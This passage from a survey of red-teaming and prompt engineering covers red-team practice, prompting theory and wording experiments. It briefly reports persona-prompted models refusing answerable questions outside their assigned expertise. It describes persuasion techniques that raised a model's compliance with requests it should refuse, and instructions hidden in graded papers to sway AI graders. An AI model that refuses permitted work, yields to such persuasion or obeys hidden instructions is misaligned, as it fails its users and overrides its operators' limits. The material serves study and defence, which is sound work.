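*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reported 28 interviews with people who deliberately provoked bad outputs from language models, at a time when formal red teams for these models barely existed. The interviewees had many different job titles, and the researchers settled on the name "red teaming" for the activity only while analysing the interviews. The work has since become more organised. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reported interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. It describes a typical sequence of guessing the risks, designing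 tests, carrying them out and proposing remedies.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fuller accounts of how a company does this. It draws on more than 80 operations at Microsoft up to October 2024. Microsoft's red team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to how it might happen. The possible harms depend on what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model poses much more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. For the refund assistant, a team might start with money going to the wrong person or one customer seeing another's address, and pay less attention to whether the assistant can write a rude poem.

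The team also has to decide whose behaviour to imitate. Microsoft's testers play ordinary users as well as people who intend harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful response is probably worse when someone gets it by accident than when someone has worked to produce it, yet they find that most safety research assumes an attacker. In one operation, testers posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, and held long conversations with a chatbot. Few of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed used any research about users. When asked whom they were protecting, the interviewees named groups as different as teenagers, gullible people and customers of their own platform.

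Exploration is hard to plan because detailed instructions make testers concentrate on problems the organisers already suspect, while vague ones may lead to findings that have little to do with real use. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined this trade-off in six published exercises, alongside a survey of 104 research papers. Crowdworkers and visitors at public events typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Experts had more freedom and time, and in two exercises red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release. A short exercise with a large crowd may therefore produce many findings but leave difficult areas untested.

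Red-teamers report different experiences with automation. Microsoft's team built software that generates test inputs, runs them in bulk and scores the responses, and the team says it covers many more risks than people could by hand. Of 15 red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. These were different tools in different companies, so both accounts may be accurate. Microsoft's team still calls in specialists in fields such as medicine, where it finds model graders less reliable.

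When testers find a problem, they have to record it in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Microsoft's template covers the system, the kind of user, the steps taken, the weakness and the resulting harm. The team may also need to repeat the input many times to see how often the problem occurs. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts for office scenes that didn't specify anyone's gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

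Severity is harder to judge than in ordinary computer security, where a flaw is usually repeatable and its seriousness fairly clear. When a model gives a harmful response, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team may not know why it happened or how likely it is to recur, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful at all. Much of the research deals with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers in Feffer and colleagues' survey, 69 dealt only with risks of this kind, rather than with ones that nearly everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data.

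At Microsoft, the red team reports problems and the product teams fix them. The red team then tests again, because a fix can create new weaknesses. Microsoft repeated this cycle several times with its Phi-3 models. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such fixes worked. Feffer and colleagues found that only three of the six exercises they examined had published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and that developers often gave few details of their fixes. All six found problems, and none led a developer to withhold a model.

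Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". They still thought it worthwhile, because in all six cases it revealed harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. To make future exercises more informative, they drew up questions for organisers to answer. Before starting, organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, what threat they are testing for, and what would count as success. They should also record who took part and how much time and access those people had. Afterwards, they should state who will see the report and who is responsible for fixing the problems. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with outside evaluators in 2026 cover some of these points, mainly access and publication.

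A well-planned exercise can still fail because of its place in the organisation. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red-teaming began only after the software was built, when fixing a serious problem causes delays and is expensive. One recalled his manager hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the team should let the defenders win. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. In another, the testers checked whether the model would repeat any of four to five thousand listed sensitive words, which could only find problems already on the list. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, so that regulators would look at somebody else.

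These interviewees were young, and more than half had under a year of experience, so the study can't show how common such pressure is in China or anywhere else. Microsoft's account is also limited, because it comes from an established team describing its own work and gives no figures for how many faults the team missed or how many of its findings the company fixed.

### The toll on red-teamers

Red-teamers often have to make a model produce cruel or disturbing material and study the result. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. Unlike content moderators, who review what other people have made, red-teamers may spend hours playing an abuser or an extremist. Pendse and colleagues draw on earlier interviews and press reports to describe red-teamers with persistent guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic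 stress. They also cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers reported feeling worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

Nobody knows how common these psychological effects are, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* notes how little research there is on them. Pendse and colleagues argue for protecting red-teamers but don't measure harm, and much of their evidence comes from comparable activities. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, but the signs were weaker when she appeared only as text. However, red-teamers in a study by Anthropic mostly felt positive about their tasks.

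The amount of exposure to harmful content probably affects how much it harms red-teamers. *AURA* (2024) found lasting psychological effects among people whose work exposes them to such content, but the red-teamers in the study spent fewer hours on it and used support services less than the others did. The researchers suggest that this was because red-teaming was not yet an established full-time job, and they found growing nervousness about rising demand for it. Red-teamers' hours of exposure may increase as companies hire them permanently.

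Pendse and colleagues suggest remedies drawn from other professions. Actors have routines for stepping out of a role and talking about how it felt. Red-teamers could do the same after a session, or use a separate computer profile for the characters they play. Managers could vary people's assignments, as some employers of social workers do, and appoint someone who knows the work well enough to notice distress. Confidentiality agreements make it harder for red-teamers to seek support outside the company, but Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may not cover feelings. If so, red-teamers from different companies could talk about the strain without revealing what they found. The researchers did not test these proposals on red-teamers.

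Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support, and one red-teamer said that staff had to look after their own mental health. At one company, managers gradually gave the testing of AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Microsoft's team thinks testers need mental health support and the ability to stop when necessary. Neglect harms testers and probably also makes the testing worse, since people who are exhausted or about to leave are unlikely to look hard for problems.

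### Shared skills and different ones

Prompt writers and red-teamers both have to notice what an instruction leaves out, and they spend much of their time reading transcripts closely. They need to know the field in which people will use the system, because someone who doesn't understand refunds or medicine won't recognise a subtle mistake about them. They have to keep good records and avoid drawing conclusions from a single response. A person who is good at one job could probably learn much of the other.

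After finding a failure, a prompt writer fixes it and tries to make the system behave consistently, which takes patience with test sets and some statistics. A red-teamer wants to know how much damage the failure could do and what else might go wrong in a similar way. This takes more imagination about how people behave, including people in distress and people who mean harm. A prompt writer can stop when the failure rate is low enough for the business, but a red-teamer who finds nothing can't be sure whether the system is safe or the search was poor. Red-teamers also have to cope with unpleasant material and deliver bad news to colleagues who want to release a product.

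Interviews and logs show what people do, but not whether it works. The developers who disagreed about putting examples in prompts may all have been right about their own tasks, or some may have been misled by a few lucky responses. To find out, someone would have to run the same prompts with and without examples, on the same model and cases.

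## What theory says a prompt can do

The developers who disagreed about putting examples in prompts had only their own experience to rely on. Several research groups have tried to work out mathematically how a prompt changes a model's output and what no prompt could achieve. Most of their proofs concern simplified models, so they are more useful for understanding why prompting goes wrong than for deciding what to write.

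### Prompting as inference

Someone who opens an unknown book at a table of drug doses will guess that it is a medical book and expect the next page to be in the same style. A model trained to predict text faces a similar problem, because what comes next depends on what sort of document it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this is why prompts work. The prompt is evidence about the kind of document, and the model acts as if it were weighing that evidence. For each kind of document c:

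P(y | x) = sum over all c of P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

Suppose that, for a medical question, a model gives expert text a weight of 0.2 and casual text a weight of 0.8. The prompt contains a cue, such as a technical term, that is four times more likely to appear in expert text than in casual text. Multiplying the expert weight by four gives 0.8, the same as the casual weight, so after rescaling the weights to sum to 1, each is 0.5. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the expert weight to 0.8, and a third raises it to 0.94.

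If expert text gives the right answer 90% of the time and casual text 40%, the chance of a right answer is 50% without a cue, 65% with one and 80% with two. More cues can bring it close to 90% but no higher, unless the prompt also supplies facts that the expert text lacks. The effect of a cue also depends on the initial weight on expert text. The same cue would raise a weight of 0.001 only to 0.004, a change too small to notice, so an edit with no visible effect in one prompt may have a large effect in another.

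Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples in the prompt, a model will identify the right kind of document. The proof assumes that the model learned its training data perfectly, and that the data included this kind of document and it was distinct enough from the others. They then trained small models on five kinds of artificial text. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the models failed on kinds of text that were missing from their training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, perhaps because a list of examples looks unlike an ordinary document. The developers who avoided examples may therefore have been right to do so, at least for some tasks.

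The formula also fits a real language model, at least on a narrow task. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample answers typical of a particular personality, then measured how often it answered new yes-or-no questions as that personality would. They multiplied the starting odds by the evidence from the examples, as in the calculation above, but gave each further example less weight. Their predictions for settings not used in the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The answers changed slowly at first as examples were added, then abruptly.

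The main objection to treating in-context learning as Bayesian inference is that models break a rule such inference must obey. If you expect further coin flips to move your forecast of heads from 70% to 75% on average, your forecast should already be 75%. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this rule in three experiments and concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. They are probably right that models don't do strict Bayesian inference, but it is still a useful approximation to say that a prompt shifts weight among patterns the model has already learned.

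### Tasks that a prompt cannot specify

If prompts only shift weight among learned patterns, some tasks should be out of their reach. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with coin flips, for which they could calculate the ideal predictions exactly (*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, 2025). They trained small networks on flips from coins of every possible bias. In theory, a long enough prompt can prepare such a network to predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, because a run of flips with few heads indicates that coin.

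No prompt could fully prepare the network for a coin that was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. A prompt of mostly tails suggests only the 20% coin, and an even mix of heads and tails suggests a fair coin. No sequence of flips suggests both extremes while ruling out everything between them. Even soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to the network in place of words, did not solve this, but changing the network's weights did.

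Genewein and colleagues also expect prompts to fail on tasks that are substantially new to the model. They concede that it is hard to say what is new to a large model when nobody outside the company that made it has seen its training data.

A prompt can also fail because it doesn't fully specify the task. For example, it might not say how to handle two $60 refunds on one order. If two shops with different policies on this use the same prompt, the assistant will be wrong for one of them. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) argues more generally that whenever a prompt carries too little information to identify the task, some error remains no matter how much data there is.

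Excluding a behaviour is harder than encouraging one, because a prompt can make a behaviour less likely without ever reducing its probability to zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, no system prompt can fully exclude a behaviour to which a model still gives some probability. The proof assumes that the model is a mixture of wanted and unwanted components, that the unwanted component is distinguishable from the rest and stays unwanted under every prompt, that the system prompt can shift the balance only by a limited amount, and that users can write long enough prompts. A shop that must never refund more than $100 should therefore put the limit in the payment tool's code as well as in the prompt.

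### Which outputs are within reach

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, asks which states an operator can steer a system into. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to prompts. They took a fixed piece of text x₀ and put a prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set is every output that some such prompt can produce:

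Rₖ(x₀) = { y : some prompt u of at most k tokens makes the model output y after u and x₀ }

A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and target outputs if at most a share ε of the targets can't be produced by adding a prompt of k tokens or fewer to the corresponding text.

Their main theorem concerns a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Let d be the size of the part of the layer's output that comes from the fixed text alone and points away from the target. If d is greater than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target. Here γ depends on the layer's weights and the fixed text, and the limit kγ grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The theorem does not cover a whole model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

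Bhargava and colleagues studied whole models by experiment. They gave Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b short passages from Wikipedia and used search programs to look for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce a chosen next token. The searches found a prompt for the token that actually came next in more than 97% of cases, and for the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely in at least 85%. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the searches succeeded for only 46% of them on Falcon-7b, but as few as four prompt tokens could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. The true figures may be higher, because a search can miss a prompt that exists.

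These results should worry anyone who questions models for a living. If a few well-chosen tokens can make an unlikely word the most likely one, then a startling sentence obtained after hundreds of attempts mainly shows that some prompt can produce it.

However, the targets were single tokens, and the researchers always took the model's most likely token. Whole responses are much harder to control. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are 65,536¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 65,536³⁰⁰ responses of 300 tokens. At temperature zero each prompt produces one response, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of those responses. Nearly all the others are gibberish, though, so this limit matters less in practice than it might seem.

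Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar count in one of several proofs about prompt length in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They also proved that a short prompt loses its influence over the later parts of a long enough answer, and that the user's question eventually loses its influence when the prompt is much longer than the answer. Both results describe what happens as lengths grow without limit. Models routinely answer different questions about the same long document, so ordinary prompts must be well short of that extreme.

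A product also needs to reach an output from more than one starting point, since the shop's assistant has to work whatever the customer writes first. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, therefore separates reachability from controllability, which means reaching the output from every, or nearly every, starting point. It adds calibration, which is how closely the output matches the request.

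The method treats the model as a black box and estimates these properties from samples. Suppose the possible results are divided into N ranges and the goal is to find every range that turns up with probability p or more. The chance of missing one such range in m attempts is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With ten ranges and p at 5%, 104 attempts bring that bound below 5%. Repeating this from many opening messages, and keeping only the ranges reached from all of them, gives an estimate of what is controllable.

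In one test, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and told them after each attempt exactly how far off they were. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Even with this feedback, the models often overshot. Examples helped Qwen and Gemma more than feedback did, but feedback helped SmolLM more, so the value of examples may depend on the model as well as the task.

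Larger models did better, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given no examples still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated on simpler tasks, such as producing a text of a given length. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models, and their guarantees hold only for the prompts, openings and scoring method they chose.

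### Finding a prompt and trusting it

Even when a good prompt exists, a sensible person may never think of it. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) considers a model trained on flips of two equally common coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. To make the model predict 70% heads, three heads are a better prompt than the more obvious two heads and a tail. The 70% coin is 3.5 times as likely as the other to land heads, so each head is evidence for it and each tail is evidence against it. By the formula above, the model will predict 69% heads after three heads, but only 61% after two heads and a tail. The best prompt doesn't resemble the desired output, and only someone who knows the training data can see why.

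Programs that search for prompts on real language models often produce strings of tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how researchers pose the search problem, and propose a method that looks for readable prompts. Bhargava and colleagues' reachability figures also come from machine searches, so they are not estimates of what a person could achieve by writing prompts.

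Searching for a prompt can also be slow. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a working prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses models built to be difficult, so everyday searches may be much easier. Bhargava and colleagues' longer searches took about two minutes per target on the smaller models.

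A prompt that succeeds in testing may still fail on new cases. Yu and colleagues proved that the number of test cases needed to guarantee that results carry over grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For a 500-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula requires about 4.4 million cases to be 95% sure that the measured success rate is within ten percentage points of the true one. The number is this large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, including one chosen because it happened to suit the test cases. For a single prompt fixed in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires only 185 fresh cases, which is a strong argument for the held-out cases in the prompt writer's cycle.

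Picking the best prompt takes more data than measuring how well one performs. Wenliang and colleagues compared many prompts for predicting film reviews on versions of GPT-2 and Gemma-3. With 250 reviews they rarely identified the best prompt, and they needed about 1,700 for an even chance of finding it. Missing it may matter little, since many prompts were nearly as good, but it means two careful teams can easily recommend different prompts.

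Advice that works for one model may not work for another either. A prompt of ten heads in a row would work very well on the model trained on two coins, but a model trained on coins of every bias would predict about 92% heads, far from the 70% the writer wanted. Commercial models differ in more complicated ways, but *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) similarly reports that a good prompt for GPT-4o was not necessarily good for GPT-5. It suggests that detailed procedures can hinder a model that reasons well without them, and recommends testing prompts on the model that will run them.

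## Experiments that change only the wording

The most direct way to measure the effect of wording is to keep the model and the questions fixed, change a phrase in the prompt, and count the right answers. Researchers have tested a lot of popular advice this way, including saying please, promising the model a tip, and telling it that it is a world-class physicist. Little of it raises accuracy on average, but wording can still determine whether a model gets a particular question right, and whether it does so every time.

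### "Please" and "I order you"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) began a series of such tests at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School with *Prompting Science Report 1*. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the subject score about 65% on it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered every question 100 times with each of four prompts. The baseline prompt told the model how to format its answer, and one variant left that instruction out. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

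Across all the questions, the polite and commanding prompts did about equally well. Only one of six comparisons showed a clear difference, in favour of "please" on GPT-4o mini. Individual questions showed much larger differences, which cancelled out across the full set. GPT-4o got one question right 61 percentage points more often with one of these openings, and another question 63 points more often with the other. These were the most extreme of 198 differences, but with 100 runs of each prompt they are far too large to be due to chance. Someone who had tried both openings on just one of those questions would have wrongly concluded that politeness generally helps or hurts.

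The layout instruction had a more consistent effect, but its size depended on how often a model had to be right to pass a question. This table gives the change in the share of questions passed when the prompt included the instruction:

| To pass a question, the model had to be right in | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| all 100 runs | +8.6 points | +12.1 points |
| at least 90 runs | +5.6 points | +10.1 points |
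| at least 51 runs | +1.5 points | −1.5 points |

The differences in the last row are small enough to be chance, so the instruction has no clear benefit by that standard. By the strictest standard, however, it helps more than any other sentence in the prompt.

### Usually right and always right

Suppose the shop's assistant handles a certain kind of refund correctly 90% of the time. It easily passes a majority standard, but it gets ten such refunds right in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A new prompt that raised its success rate to 99% would not change the majority result, but it would raise the chance of ten in a row to 90%. Something similar probably happened in the Wharton test, where the layout instruction seems to have made the model consistently right on questions it already usually got right. That kind of improvement would help the shop, but not a user who asks the same question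 several times and takes the most common answer.

Meincke and colleagues also compared the models with random guessing, which gets 25% of the questions right. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o was right in all 100 runs on about 30% of the questions, which they concluded was not significantly better than guessing. This comparison understates the model's performance, because someone who guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting a question right once, but almost no chance of getting it right in all 100 runs, or even in 51.

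Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, but they still aren't perfectly consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and across a whole family, their average fell to 85.8%.

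Much of that fall is arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. Each family of questions also grew from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so 86% is not an estimate of how consistently these models handle ordinary requests. Better wording would not have fixed most of the errors, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and a clearer question doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture.

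### Step-by-step reasoning, tips and personas

"Think step by step" used to be some of the best prompting advice. It made sense because a model that writes out the steps of a calculation can base its final answer on them. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem before answering, whether or not the user asks.

The second Wharton report found that telling a model to reason in steps has lost much of its value. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, the instruction modestly improved the average performance of models not trained to reason this way, but it also made their answers more variable, which is a problem for anyone who needs the right answer every time. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer. The advice was sound, but developers have built most of its benefit into the models.

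There was less reason to expect threats and tips to work. The third report tested both on difficult benchmarks and found no significant improvement overall. Performance on some individual questions again changed dramatically, but there was no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question. A prompt writer can't make use of these changes, because choosing the wording that produces the right answer would require already knowing that answer.

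The fourth report dealt with personas. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged users to give a model a role, such as a maths teacher or a tax expert. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, describes a test of six models on nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 similarly demanding ones in science, engineering and law. Expert personas brought no consistent gain over a prompt without a persona, even when the expertise matched the question. Any gains were small and limited to particular models.

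Telling the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Models told to be experts in a field unrelated to the question sometimes refused to answer because it was outside their expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. For factual work, Meincke's advice on personas was "don't overcomplicate it", though he still finds them very useful for changing a response's tone and presentation.

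All four reports measured whether models got difficult questions right. Wording may have much more influence on whether a model complies with a request. In another Wharton experiment, GPT-4o mini complied with 33.3% of requests that its training should have led it to refuse. When the researchers added classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, it complied with 72.0%. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so those rates are a poor guide to current models. Still, a model's refusal of a blunt request doesn't give a red-teamer good evidence that it will refuse a more persuasive one.

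### Sensitive models or rigid graders?

Early experiments suggested that models were very sensitive to how a prompt was formatted. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting details such as spacing, separators and capital letters, and found that accuracy on some models varied by up to 76 percentage points. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, cites this result and a later comparison by He and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to formatting than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it.

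In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity to wording came from the grading. Many benchmarks used graders that searched for an exact wording. Others compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible options, without reading a written answer. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it would give the correct answer in an unexpected form.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, then compared the usual graders with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual grading, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the language model as grader, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models on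 that benchmark also varied much less between prompts. A rule-based grader could do equally well if it was flexible enough. On mathematics problems, accuracy varied as little with a program that recognised equivalent expressions as it did with the language model.

People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the model grader. By their grading, only 52% of 50 GPQA questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts, a variation that an average score can hide. Hua and colleagues take the overall results as evidence that wording hardly matters. The GPQA figure is weaker evidence against that view than it looks, because a model with an independent 5% chance of error on each prompt would get all 12 right only 54% of the time. Even so, a single prompt is an unreliable test of whether a model can answer a particular question.

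A model grader can also pass responses that should fail. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues that gave models ten instructions at once. A model grader marked 65.7% of the responses as following all ten, while a program that checked the instructions found that only 21.3% did. If a grader misses the failures that distinguish prompts, it can make them look equally good.

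Hua and colleagues are probably right about average accuracy on recent models. But a badly formatted answer is sometimes a real failure rather than a grading problem. If the refund assistant writes "eighty dollars" and the payment tool accepts only "80.00", the customer doesn't get the money, even though a person would understand the answer.

Eliav gave five newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models) identical rules written as plain text, prose, a table or markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols. Markdown is the conventional choice, but it had no reliable advantage on any of the five. For most of the models, format made little difference to how many rules they followed. The exception was Gemini, which, when given 40 rules, followed 18 percentage points fewer of them in prose than in plain text. In many of the failed cases, it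 printed a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of the essay.

Format mattered more when Eliav buried facts in very long documents, but no general rule about formatting would have predicted its effects. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model found nearly all the facts in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku found only 38% of them in plain text, compared with 82% to 87% in the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, however, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, at 87%, and found only 67% in markdown, mostly because it more often replied that it had too little information.

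### Following many rules at once

System prompts tend to grow because people add rules in response to new failures. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding instructions with IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when given all 500. Models tended to favour instructions earlier in the list. Some were almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly, while others declined from the start.

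That limit is already out of date. Arize repeated the test in May 2026 and found that current models included all 500 words (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half of 2,000. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems and ran only a few trials at each length, but the improvement is far too large for these facts to explain it.

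Eliav's results from July 2026 look much worse. The models had to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, and a response counted as perfect only if it obeyed them all. Claude Sonnet 5's responses were perfect 94% of the time with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, no model was perfect more than 2% of the time, whatever the format.

Scoring explains part of the difference, since a model that follows 98% of 80 rules scores 98% on Arize's measure and usually zero on Eliav's. But it can't explain all of it, because if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 80 rules as it did at ten, about 60% of its responses would still have been perfect. The rules must have become harder to follow together. Besides words to include, Eliav's rules covered words to avoid, the length of the essay, the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence. Fitting dozens of required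 words into an essay of fixed length is harder than adding them to a report of any length.

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) reached a similar conclusion at IBM using prompts with up to ten instructions. They found that tension between instructions was an important reason performance fell as instructions were added, and they built a tool that scores how much the instructions in a set conflict. A shop could use such a score to find conflicting rules, such as "keep replies under 50 words" and "always explain the full returns policy".

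The number of rules can also be a problem, even when none of them conflict. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and rules that each replaced one word with another, so no rule could interfere with any other. The model's accuracy on individual replacements still fell below 95% beyond about 37 rules, though current models would surely do better.

### When instructions come from different people

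A prompt may also contain conflicting instructions from different people. The shop's system prompt limits refunds to $100, but a customer writes that the manager has approved $240. The wording of either text may strengthen or weaken the model's tendency to follow the system prompt over the customer's message.

Moving rules from the system prompt to the user's message can change how many of them a model follows, even when nobody disputes the rules. With 160 rules, Eliav found that the move raised the share Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered the share Gemini followed by 8.7. There was no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Developers therefore can't assume that a model is more likely to follow a rule just because it is in the system prompt.

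Wharton Generative AI Labs tested how AI graders handle directly conflicting instructions by hiding instructions in the papers being graded, across about 40,000 trials. The hidden text raised GPT-4o mini's marks by nearly 20 percentage points on average but had a negligible effect on most of the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as long-winded instructions at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers could sway it. The models that resisted almost never mentioned finding anything suspicious, so a teacher reading their comments wouldn't learn that a student had tried to cheat.

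These results are encouraging, but a customer is harder to ignore than a stray sentence in a document, because the assistant is supposed to do much of what customers ask and must work out which requests the shop would allow. So resistance to hidden text is weak evidence that the assistant will keep to the $100 limit.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Customers rarely explain everything in their first message. One might start with "I want my money back", mention two messages later that there were two coats, and then add that a voucher paid for one of them. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how well models cope with this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents, and split each into pieces. Another model then played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

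Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given all at once. Rewording explained little of the drop, since models given all the pieces as a list in a single message kept 95% of their original performance. Performance fell even with only two messages. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a complete answer too early, and stick to it when later messages showed it was wrong.

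Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi ran ten conversations and compared the good runs with the bad ones. Scores in the good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. Setting the temperature to zero made single-message answers much steadier but helped far less in conversations, where a gap of about 30 points remained. A small early difference can lead the model to a different first guess, and the rest of the conversation builds on that guess.

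The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank only from 39% to 33% when Laban's team retested with these newer models, though some lost just 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks. The simulated users were unrealistic because they gave out information in small pieces and never objected to a wrong answer. They also never wandered off the subject and always supplied everything the model needed in the end, so Laban expects larger losses with real users.

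The loss appears to be smaller for systems that look up documents before they answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had written so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. For some search methods, much of the drop came from rewording the question into conversational clues, before the model handled more than one message. In such a system, the user's words have to suit the search program as well as the model.

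A user who notices a conversation going wrong can start a new one and put everything into the first message. Developers can get some of the same benefit by having the software repeat earlier messages. On four of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction and 59 when it arrived in pieces. Adding a final message that restated all the pieces raised the score to 77. But developers can't predict which message will be last, and repeating everything at every turn raised the score from 59 to only 65. In Handa and Azad's tests, similar repetition nearly closed the gap, but only for some search methods.

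### What still helps

The most reliable way to improve a prompt is to add information that the model needs and can't infer. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short prompts such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" with versions that added a role or rules, context, and the desired answer format. Scores across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rose from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8. The largest gain was in programming, where the short prompt, "Generate code for user input", was very vague. Letting the model ask questions first also helped, but less, and took an extra exchange.

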